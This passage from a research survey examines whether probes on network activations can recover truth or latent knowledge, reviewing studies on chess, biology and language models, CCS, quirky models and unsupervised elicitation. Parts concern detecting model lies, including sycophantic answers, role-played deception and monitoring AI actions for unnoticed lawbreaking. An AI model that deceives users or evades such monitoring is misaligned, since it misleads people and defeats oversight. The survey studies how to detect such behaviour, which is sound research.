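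So at least some of the knowledge in a superhuman network seems to lie along directions, and people can learn some of it. We can't tell from this study how much of the rest is like this. Schut and colleagues looked only for sparse linear vectors, and they say they may have overlooked concepts stored in other ways. A concept that lay along a curve, or changed sign with the type of position, would not have been among the candidates. The teachability filter then selected for concepts that transfer easily.

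This experiment also differs from truth probing because AlphaZero, like MuZero, doesn't read sentences, and nobody asked it a question. The vectors represent concepts it uses in choosing moves. Even if a network represented every such concept linearly, it might not represent the answer to a human question linearly, because the answer may depend on how the concepts combine. In Othello-GPT, for example, a direction represents whether a disc is "mine" (belongs to the player about to move), and whose turn it is follows from whether the move number is odd or even. A disc's colour depends on both, but a linear probe can't read it.

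### A chess network that seems to grow alien

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a more pessimistic result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a language-model-style network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They fitted probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18, using positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight on a secure advanced square. The best probes in the early layers were right up to about 85% of the time, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

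They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations", and that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. The objection to truth probes predicts such a divergence, but the same numbers have several more ordinary explanations.

The late layers may have dropped the concepts rather than re-encoded them in an alien form, and a linear probe can't distinguish between the two. A network may use whether a knight is well placed to evaluate a move, but afterwards only the evaluation has to reach the output. Othello-GPT shows a mild version of this. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer and 4.6% at the eighth and last, where the network needs only its list of moves.

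A more flexible probe might tell them apart, and Lomasov and colleagues tried one. Their linear probes read the activations at one point in the input, the proposed move, while a small neural network read all 79 points. The network did worse everywhere, including on ordinary chess, where it scored 57–67% against 77–86% for the best linear method. With the right weights, it could have reproduced a linear probe exactly, so its lower scores must come from the difficulty of fitting it. Its failure in the late layers is therefore very weak evidence of what those layers contain.

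The likely cause is a shortage of data. The standard chess positions came from a test suite with about 100 examples of each concept, and a linear probe on this network has 1,024 weights. With so few examples, a concept that is still in the activations but no longer prominent can be very hard to find.

The early layers' good scores also need scrutiny, because the study had no untrained network for comparison and no floor of the kind Garg proposes. Two of the six concepts are advances of the pawns on one side of the board. If the network's chosen move is itself such an advance, a probe reading the activations at that move may only be detecting which move it is. In that case, the early layers no more "think like humans" than the list of moves does, and there was less human-like representation to lose.

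Lomasov and colleagues' other main result is that probes fitted to ordinary chess did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. They take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning principles. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their table shows drops of 1.5 to 12 percentage points. They used only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. At 75% accuracy, a test on 40 positions with the concept and 40 without it has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points either way.

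A lower probe score on new data doesn't necessarily mean a worse representation. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which he could compute the most that anyone could predict from the data. When he changed the kind of data, the share of variation that a probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the maximum also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Relative to that maximum, the network did as well as before. Chess960 positions might likewise be harder for anyone to classify, including the experts.

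The late layers of the chess network could still use alien concepts. Othello-GPT also seemed to have hardly any linear representation of the discs until someone probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and the chess network's late layers could contain a similar concept. To show that they do, someone would have to find the concept, or at least change the activations and see the moves change. Lomasov and colleagues didn't try this intervention. Even if the late layers do use alien concepts, the study compares layers of one network, so it doesn't show that a stronger network is more alien than a weaker one.

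### Networks trained on biological data

Networks trained on proteins, genes and cells are in some ways closer to the superhuman case than game-playing networks are, since biologists don't know everything that governs the data. Most recent work on them uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept.

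*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 directions for the protein model ESMC, with 64 of them active at each position in a protein. The language model GPT-5 wrote a biological description for every direction, and the descriptions are sorted into 14 categories such as binding sites and structural motifs. Some directions could still track concepts that biologists lack, because a language model asked to describe a pattern will nearly always produce a description, and these descriptions use the vocabulary biologists already have. A direction that tracked something unknown to biology might get a plausible label that fits only some of the cases, so the important test is how well each description predicts when its direction will be active on new proteins.

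Other studies look for directions that match known biology. *SAE-RNA* (2025) summarises work on protein models in which some directions corresponded to common structural elements and functional motifs. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares 8,192 directions from a model of the human genome with known sites where proteins attach to DNA and regulate genes. Such comparisons can confirm that a network represents some of our concepts, but they are much less informative about directions that match nothing, which could be undiscovered biology or noise. Like the AlphaZero study, these studies look only for directions.

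Of the studies here, Garg's analysis of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, comes closest to a question humans ask. Measurements of a gene vary from cell to cell partly because the cells differ and partly because the instrument catches only some of the molecules. Garg tested how well a probe could use scGPT's activations to predict a quantity that depends on the real differences. In one dataset the probe explained 81% of the variation, but measurement depth alone explained 60%. In another the figures were 57% and 13%. As a share of the range between what depth alone explained and the most the data could reveal, the two results are similar, at 57% and 52%. Across four datasets this share ranged from 28% to 57%.

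So scGPT contains a partial answer to a question that biologists care about. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, because Garg compressed scGPT's activations to 64 numbers before probing them. But some of his probes were nonlinear, so the limits of linear probes can't fully explain the missing part. The model may never have computed the whole answer.

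## Do today's language models have one truth direction or several?

Researchers can check directly whether answers to different kinds of human question share one direction in a language model or each kind has its own. They fit a probe to labelled statements of one kind and test it on another.

Results so far suggest that current models have a truth direction that works for many kinds of statement and others that work for only a few. A probe fitted to narrow data tends to find a mixture of them.

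### Sentences with "not"

The early evidence favoured a single direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested three sizes of the model LLaMA-2 on thousands of simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the two larger versions, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes fitted to comparisons between numbers classified translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, although the two sets of statements have little in common except being true or false. The models also used this information. Adding one such truth direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false translations moved its verdict 85% of the way towards the one it gave on true translations.

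But the directions didn't always match. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was roughly the reverse of the one for "smaller than" statements, though in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds shared a direction. Probes fitted only to affirmative sentences had also repeatedly failed on sentences containing "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained that failure by adding a second direction. Let s be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let g be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations as

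a ≈ μ + s·t_G + s·g·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic. The general direction t_G points from false to true in every sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. It behaves like the bridge example in which the sign flips with the material, except that the context is now the word "not".

A probe fitted only to affirmative sentences learns t_G + t_P, since g never changes. The direction it would need for negated sentences is t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between these two sums is

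(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

The probe therefore carries over to negated sentences if t_G is the longer vector, guesses if the two are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if t_P is longer. Training on both kinds of sentence prevents this. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards.)

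A classifier built on t_G also did better in a more realistic test. The researchers gave the model role-playing scenarios, such as one where an estate agent has a termite problem to hide, and sorted 104 of its replies into clear lies and clear truths. The t_G classifier got 94% of them right, compared with 79% for an ordinary labelled probe and 73% for CCS.

Bürger and colleagues found no third direction of similar importance when they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or", but they claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. When they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so something specific to cities must have remained.

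### The balance between the two directions changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect at telling true from false in other statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, these probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, they worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

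The formula above explains this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the vectors, the cosine is −0.58, and the probe should tend to label true statements false and false statements true. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, so the cosine is zero. By layer 16, t_G accounts for more than t_P. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 in a closely related model, so the paper concludes that their two-dimensional picture describes a transition between layers rather than a structure that persists across them.

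Marks and Tegmark had seen the same rotation in LLaMA-2-13B. From the early layers to the later ones, the directions for city statements and their negations went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent whether a city and a country are closely associated, which correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. In their account, the later layers compute something closer to truth.

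This failure should be detectable even on superhuman questions. Adding "not" reverses the truth of a simple statement whatever the answer is, so a probe that labels a statement and its negation the same way is wrong about one of them. But methods that look for the direction of greatest variance are at risk of this failure. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) combined affirmative and negated pairs in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and looked for the direction along which true and false versions differed most. The result was almost parallel to the polarity-sensitive direction (cosine 0.96) but much less aligned with the general one (cosine 0.16).

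More capable models seem to handle negation better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Together with the "larger than" result, this suggests that models represent truth in a more unified way as they improve. If the objection were right, we would expect the opposite for models beyond human level.

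The trend is weaker evidence than it looks because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and tested each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect how far each had processed the sentence by the layer tested.

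### Counting and arithmetic

Negation is a simple operation that a later layer can resolve. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also used nine tasks that differ in how much work it takes to check a statement. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in activations that lies along each task's own truth direction, at layer 25 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| Task | What the model must check | Example | Share of variance |
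|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| F1 | One fact and "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany. | 1.1% |
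| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. | 1.1% |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Probes for F0 to F3 became nearly perfect in the early or middle layers. For the other tasks, a usable direction appeared in later layers and was often weaker. F3 may be one of the easier tasks because the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting.

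A probe fitted to F3 got an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, close to guessing, while a probe fitted to F4 itself got 0.82. The drop began as soon as the list contained three cities, and a similar boundary appeared in all four models tested, two Llamas and two Gemmas with 2 to 9 billion parameters. These tasks involve only cities, countries and small numbers, so even with familiar concepts, a model can store its answers in a way that a probe fitted to a slightly different task fails to detect.

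This conclusion holds only if the F4 probe's 0.82 reflects the answer, and the paper can't rule out that the probe relies partly on some surface feature of the statements. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe fitted to A2 scored below 0.65 on A3, but even a probe fitted to A3 scored only 0.59 when the prompt included the question of whether the sum was correct. A small model may not have finished a three-step calculation by the end of the sentence, in which case no probe could find the answer. The paper didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, which might have shown how often this happened.

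Similarity of subject doesn't predict which tasks share a direction. At layer 25, a probe fitted to one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. Yet a direction learned from a task with two cities failed on a task with five.

### Instructions and surrounding text

Changing the prompt can also change the direction, even when the statement stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the simplest city tasks, the truth direction with the instruction was almost at right angles to the one without it. Differently worded instructions gave directions similar to one another. In the Llama models, instructions also made probes fitted to arithmetic work better on city facts. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes fitted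 to the counting tasks.

The paper's control experiments suggest that the shift in the truth direction depends on the wording of the prompt, not just on whether it asks for the truth. When the researchers kept the question and dropped "Answer", the direction stayed close to the original. When they kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with "Green table running bright.", the direction moved in most layers, though less than with a real instruction, and the pattern of transfer between tasks stayed much the same as with no instruction.

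One possible reason is that the probe reads the last token. In a bare statement, that token is the full stop, where the model can summarise what it has read. After "Answer:", the model is about to produce a word, so its activations must start to favour one answer. The probes may be reading two stages of the same computation, and a probe fitted at one position may be unreliable at the other.

The angle between two directions can also exaggerate how different they are. An ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every dimension, but activations barely vary along most of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* puts the effective number at fewer than 100 out of 8,192 for its data from Llama-3.3-70B. It therefore weights the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the activations on the test data:

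cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)].

Suppose one probe has weights (1, 3, 0) and another has weights (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.1, so they are almost at right angles. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first entry and 0.01 along each of the others, the cosine weighted by variance is 0.92, and the probes will usually agree.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence of separate truth directions unless the probes also fail on each other's data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, some probes did fail this way, most sharply in certain layers. Researchers can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will fail on superhuman questions,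 because calculating it requires a second probe trained on labelled answers from that domain.

Text before a statement also affects how a probe rates it, and some of this effect is appropriate. If a passage establishes that New York is in the northern hemisphere, the model should become more confident that the city's shortest day is in December. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. One probe on Llama2-7b, trained on labelled statements without any preceding text, gave statements an average probability of 0.50. That rose to 0.78 after text that supported the statement and fell to 0.24 after text that contradicted it.

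Irrelevant text also shifted the probe's output. Replacing the supporting or contradicting sentences with random characters shifted it about as far, on average, as the real sentences did, and unrelated sentences shifted it 90% as far. When Schouten and colleagues fitted the probe to examples that included relevant text, these unwanted shifts fell to a little over half the size of the shift from relevant text. Despite this instability, the model apparently uses such a direction to infer one statement from another. When they moved the activations of an earlier sentence along the direction, the probability of a statement that followed from it fell by about ten percentage points.

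### Familiar facts, obscure facts and mixtures

Vicidomini asked how much of the truth signal lies along one axis. The method is much like the principal-component method that Burns and colleagues tested. It takes pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and finds the direction along which their activations differ most overall. It uses labels only to decide which end of that direction means "true". Vicidomini then compared this direction with a probe fitted to the labels. The scores below are AUROCs on held-out pairs, all from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

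| Material | Pairs | Single axis | Labelled probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| Obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| A mixture of two datasets | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model has learned less and when the material is more varied. The evidence for the effect of knowledge is thin. The gap grows by only 0.011 between familiar and obscure facts, while Vicidomini estimates a sampling error of about 0.022 for a single score with 250 pairs. (The error of a gap may be smaller, since both scores come from the same pairs.) The study covers 14 models, and Vicidomini reports that within each family the gap is smaller for models that have learned more. But in the paper's table, the Gemma and Granite versions that had learned more facts had the larger gaps.

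The gap on mixed material is much larger, but it doesn't show that truth needs several directions there, because the labelled probe is also linear and scored 0.841 using a single direction. The comparison does show that the direction of greatest variation can be a poor choice when the data mix several kinds of fact. The earlier bridge example had the same problem, where the most common material determined the direction. This matters for methods that work without labels, since nobody can sort superhuman questions in advance into groups that share a direction.

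Vicidomini also fitted a separate axis to each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and compared the angles between them in different models. If the axes for two kinds of fact were close together in one model, they tended to be close in the others. All 91 pairs of models showed some agreement, with an average correlation of 0.80 after a correction for measurement error. The comparison left out kinds of fact on which the axis scored poorly. The result suggests that the differences between truth directions follow a pattern that separately trained models share and that someone could perhaps learn.

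The signs of these axes were less reliable. In an earlier version of the analysis with eight kinds of fact, drawing a new sample of sentences reversed two or three axes in half of the runs, even though labels were available to orient them. The reversals occurred mostly where the model had learned little. Using more kinds of fact and a different rule for choosing signs avoided the problem. Vicidomini is an independent researcher working alone, and every model in the study has fewer than four billion parameters, so the results need confirmation in larger models.

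### Fitting one probe to many kinds of statement

A probe that fails on a new task may have found the wrong direction when a better one exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested how well probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct transfer between five kinds of statement: those true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by ordinary ethical standards. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four.

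The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Post-training appears to have made these lies harder to detect. Probes fitted to ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant. Du and colleagues found that post-training preserves the direction for simple facts, which is compatible with this result because sycophantic lies are a different kind of falsehood.

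A single probe fitted to all the domains together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe, so the earlier failures didn't rule out a shared direction. However, one domain makes it doubtful that this direction represents truth alone. In that dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements are labelled as lies because they go against what the user expects. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 on it. A probe that does well on both this dataset and ordinary statements must track something closer to whether the model is doing what the user expects.

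After removing the directions that several domains shared, the researchers also found directions that worked in one domain and almost nowhere else. Some of these may reflect quirks of wording, since another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the statements. But shifting Llama-8B's activations along most of these domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers to factual questions slightly more, as expected, whereas shifting them along the general direction made it favour correct answers slightly less.

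One explanation in the paper is that the probe forms the general direction by adding up specific ones, and the model itself doesn't use the sum. The toy model with a separate direction for each material showed that a labelled probe can do this, with some loss of accuracy. If this explanation is right, success on all the training domains is little evidence that the probe will work on a new one, because the sum contains no term for the new domain.

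The better test is to leave whole tasks out of the training data, as *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) did with a varied collection of datasets. According to the summary in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes fitted to a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere, while probes fitted to more than 40 datasets generalised robustly to other tasks. This is better evidence for a shared direction than joint training on a fixed list of domains, because the probes could not learn directions specific to the new tasks.

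Probes trained on a narrow set of statements sometimes work on other kinds of questions. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to simple factual statements and used them to judge answers to multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.1-8B. These probes generally ranked the answers better than probes fitted to the exam questions themselves. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. One probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, which is a useful improvement but still includes many wrong answers.

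A superhuman question would be a new domain in a stronger sense than any of these held-out tasks, because researchers would have no labelled answers. When a probe fails on counting, they can fit another to the labelled answers and check whether the model had the information. On a superhuman question, they couldn't tell whether the model had stored the answer elsewhere or had never worked it out. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between truth and what people widely accept, and Marks and Tegmark say that their simple statements can't separate the two. People could check the answers in all the factual datasets, so a probe that tracked informed human opinion could have carried over from task to task as well as one that tracked truth.

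## Do probes work on questions harder than those people can label?

Nobody can score a probe on superhuman questions, so researchers fit it to easy questions and test it on harder ones, whose answers they know but withhold from the probe. In these experiments, which include only questions people could answer, probes fitted to labels work fairly well on the harder questions, while methods that don't use labels often find something other than truth.

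### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this kind. They trained a separate copy of each of eight open models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

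The researchers then fitted probes only to prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output agree. The labels therefore don't determine which of the two a probe will track on prompts with Bob, where they differ. This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as a share of a gap. The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts:

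share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method was an ordinary labelled probe on contrast pairs. It recovered 89% of the gap when fitted to Alice's questions and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, the researchers fitted it to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probe's average AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. Results varied widely by task. The probe recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 49% on subtraction, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.63.

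Probes on the middle layers mostly gave the correct answer even for Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. They could find that layer using only the questions they had labels for.

Methods that need no labels are appealing here because researchers can fit them directly to the hard questions. But when Mallen and colleagues did something close to this, fitting them to all the questions at once, the results got much worse.

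| Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions | Fitted to Alice's easy questions | Fitted to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | 54% | 36% |

A likely reason for the drop is that mixing Alice's prompts with Bob's gives the methods more differences to pick up. Uncertainty about which end of a direction means "true" can't explain it, because the researchers used correct labels to settle that. Phrasing the questions in many different ways had a similar effect in one model, Mistral 7B. The share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the labelled probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

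The share recovered rose with the capability of the original model, which counts against the objection. We would expect it to fall if more capable models stored their answers in less accessible ways. However, the largest of these models had 12 billion parameters, and none was close to superhuman.

### Why these answers are still human-level

The "hard" questions in this study involved larger numbers, less populous cities, books with fewer ratings, or texts that were difficult for other language models. A person with a calculator and an atlas could answer most of them. Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers so that they could score the probes. They acknowledge that their models generally can't produce anything that people would find hard to evaluate.

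The training also makes the test easier in a more important way. For Alice, the models learned from correct answers to hard questions as well as easy ones. This directly encouraged them to compute whether those statements were true and to keep the result available for output. Nobody could supply such answers to superhuman questions. Worry 2 was that a model might never connect its knowledge to sentences, but here the training made that connection. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can find an answer that the model holds in human terms but doesn't give.

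It also leaves out the most troublesome kind of model. A quirky model uses one mechanism for Alice and another for Bob, and the probe learns from the honest one. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead use a single mechanism everywhere that doesn't track truth but happens to match it wherever people can check. For example, a model might always compute what people would say. A probe fitted to the checkable questions would then fail in the same way as the human simulator.

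Success on larger numbers also doesn't guarantee success on questions that are harder in other ways. For example, probes failed to transfer from counting over two cities to counting over five.

### A loss that any property can satisfy

To prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss, Farquhar and colleagues construct a suitable probe in three steps.

1. Choose any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters.
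2. If a question has the property, give its "Yes" text a probability of 1 and its "No" text a probability of 0.
3. If it lacks the property, give the "Yes" text 0 and the "No" text 1.

The two probabilities always add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, yet it outputs "Yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" (14 letters) and "Are cats birds?" (12 letters).

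A second theorem shows that an existing probe can be changed to give any list of answers without changing the symmetrical version of the loss. Wherever the original probe disagrees with the list, the new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value. In the earlier example about cats, 0.88 and 0.18 become 0.12 and 0.82, which reverses the answer. The loss stays the same because the sum changes from 1.06 to 0.94, which is equally far from one, and the most extreme value is still 0.12 away from 0 or 1.

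The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can be one of them. Probably no direction in a model's activations separates questions with an even number of letters from the rest, for example. So the theorems remove an argument for expecting CCS to find truth, without showing that it won't. What CCS finds depends on which features are easiest to read from the activations, and finding out which ones are takes experiments.

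### A planted opinion

In one of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues asked the model Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, stated her opinion of the review, and ended with a question about what the model itself thought. The researchers had picked Alice's opinions at random. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting whether the review was positive.

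The answer was still there, since a labelled probe could find it, but nothing in the other methods favoured it over Alice's view, which was more prominent. It is less clear that those methods had found a representation of what somebody believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that the same results would follow if the probes detected only whether the prompt contained the same word twice ("positive" or "negative") or each word once.

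Another experiment removed that shortcut. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was right about everything except companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The model then read a new text that Alice had not yet labeled. The researchers fitted CCS probes from 50 different random starting points. Almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but were accurate on other topics. The two other methods were accurate on both. Someone who could check only the other topics could not have told the good CCS probes from the bad ones.

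Training a model to follow instructions seems to help. In a version of the 11-billion-parameter model T5 with such training, Alice's dislike of companies had no visible effect, and the probes followed her stated opinions only when the prompt repeated them several times. But the effect of wording is hard to avoid entirely. On questions that invite common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to take each question literally made the probes more accurate, but a researcher without labels could not tell which wording worked better.

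Farquhar and colleagues expect methods after CCS to have the same problem. A capable model can simulate what many different people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly as consistent as knowledge is, so adding more logical requirements may not single out the model's own view. They also reject Burns's guess that researchers would need to distinguish only a few truth-like features, arguing that representing the beliefs of political groups and cultures, and even superstitions, helps a model predict internet text.

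### Distractions, lopsided data and questions without answers

Methods that need no labels can appear to work very well on standard tests. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe one that does about as well as training on human labels, on tasks that include mathematics and common misconceptions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests are too easy because the data often contain no feature more prominent than truth, the examples are evenly split between true and false, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that lack each of these advantages.

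They compared three families of methods on the models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B:

- Prompting, including a version in which the model labels some examples itself and then uses them as worked examples for the next round.
- Probes, including CCS, the top principal component, and an "easy-to-hard" probe fitted to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- New combinations, such as a probe trained on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, or a weighted vote among more than a hundred random probes or principal components.

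| Difficulty | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent distraction | School maths problems, with a professor endorsing a right or wrong solution at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| A prominent distraction | Political statements, with a prompt that asks whether they are factually correct | All methods except votes among principal components tracked political leaning better than correctness |
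| Unbalanced data | Sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of them harmless in training | One method reached an AUROC of 0.87, and only with the larger model; no other exceeded 0.75 |
| No definite answer | School maths mixed with political opinions | Every method was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths |

The damage depended on how prominent the distraction was. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered performance by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Laurito and colleagues' remedy, normalising each cluster of examples separately, had worked well on film reviews but didn't noticeably help with the professor distraction.

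The easy-to-hard probe is the exception in the third row. It was trained only on comparisons between numbers, yet on the 70-billion-parameter model it distinguished malicious commands from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Its training didn't include the unbalanced data, so the imbalance couldn't hurt its performance. This result is some of the better evidence that a truth direction can carry over to a very different and more difficult task. But on the 8-billion-parameter model the same probe's AUROC was only 0.67, and on the political statements it tracked political leaning, as nearly all the other methods did.

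CCS and the top principal component did worse than on balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct. This is expected, because all the texts ending in "True" are then true and all those ending in "False" are false, so subtracting each group's average should remove truth along with the final word. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, but there they did as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

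The researchers compared confidence on maths and on opinions by mixing the two sets of scores equally and calculating what share of the total variance came from variation among the maths scores. If the two sets have the same average and the opinion scores spread only half as widely, the share is 80%. Every method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, adds that the prompting method that labels its own examples classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

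This matters when a model never computes an answer, or when the question has no definite answer in the model's terms. Ideally, the probe would then give a score near the middle, but these results suggest that it may well give a confident "Yes" or "No" that refers to something else.

No method was reliable on all three difficulties. Voting among principal components avoided the political distraction, but on a similar task it detected whether online comments were toxic instead of whether they were sexually explicit, as the prompt asked. The prompting method that labels its own examples did better on that task but had treated liberal opinions as correct.

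Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the model, and they concede that mixing school maths with political opinions is unrealistic.

### Failures nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues worry most about what happens after the tests. Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI systems are breaking the law in ways that people would miss. It chooses a probe that did well on school maths and runs it on millions of actions. If the probe is actually measuring how professional an action looks, it will still produce a score for every action, often with high confidence. The company can't check those scores because it doesn't have the right answers, which is why it needed the probe. It might not discover the mistake until serious harm had been done.

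When a probe trained on labelled data fails, the failure can normally be detected on a held-out test set. Here, that set would have to contain violations that nobody noticed. They think the best available precaution is to test methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended use, but that passing even these tests would not be enough, since real tasks may have difficulties that no one has thought of.

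### Theorems nobody had proved

In 2022 Burns wrote that a lack of good evaluations was holding up work on recovering superhuman knowledge. Mathematics may now offer a good evaluation, because in 2026 AI systems settled many open questions with proofs that a computer can check. The answers, unknown when mathematicians posed the questions, are now public.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on the most suitable collection, 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues had gathered these conjectures and written them in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A model succeeds by proving either a conjecture or its negation, so each success labels a conjecture "true" or "false". Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures with a limit of $50 per attempt. On a random subset of 100, the best model settled 44% with a limit of $200.

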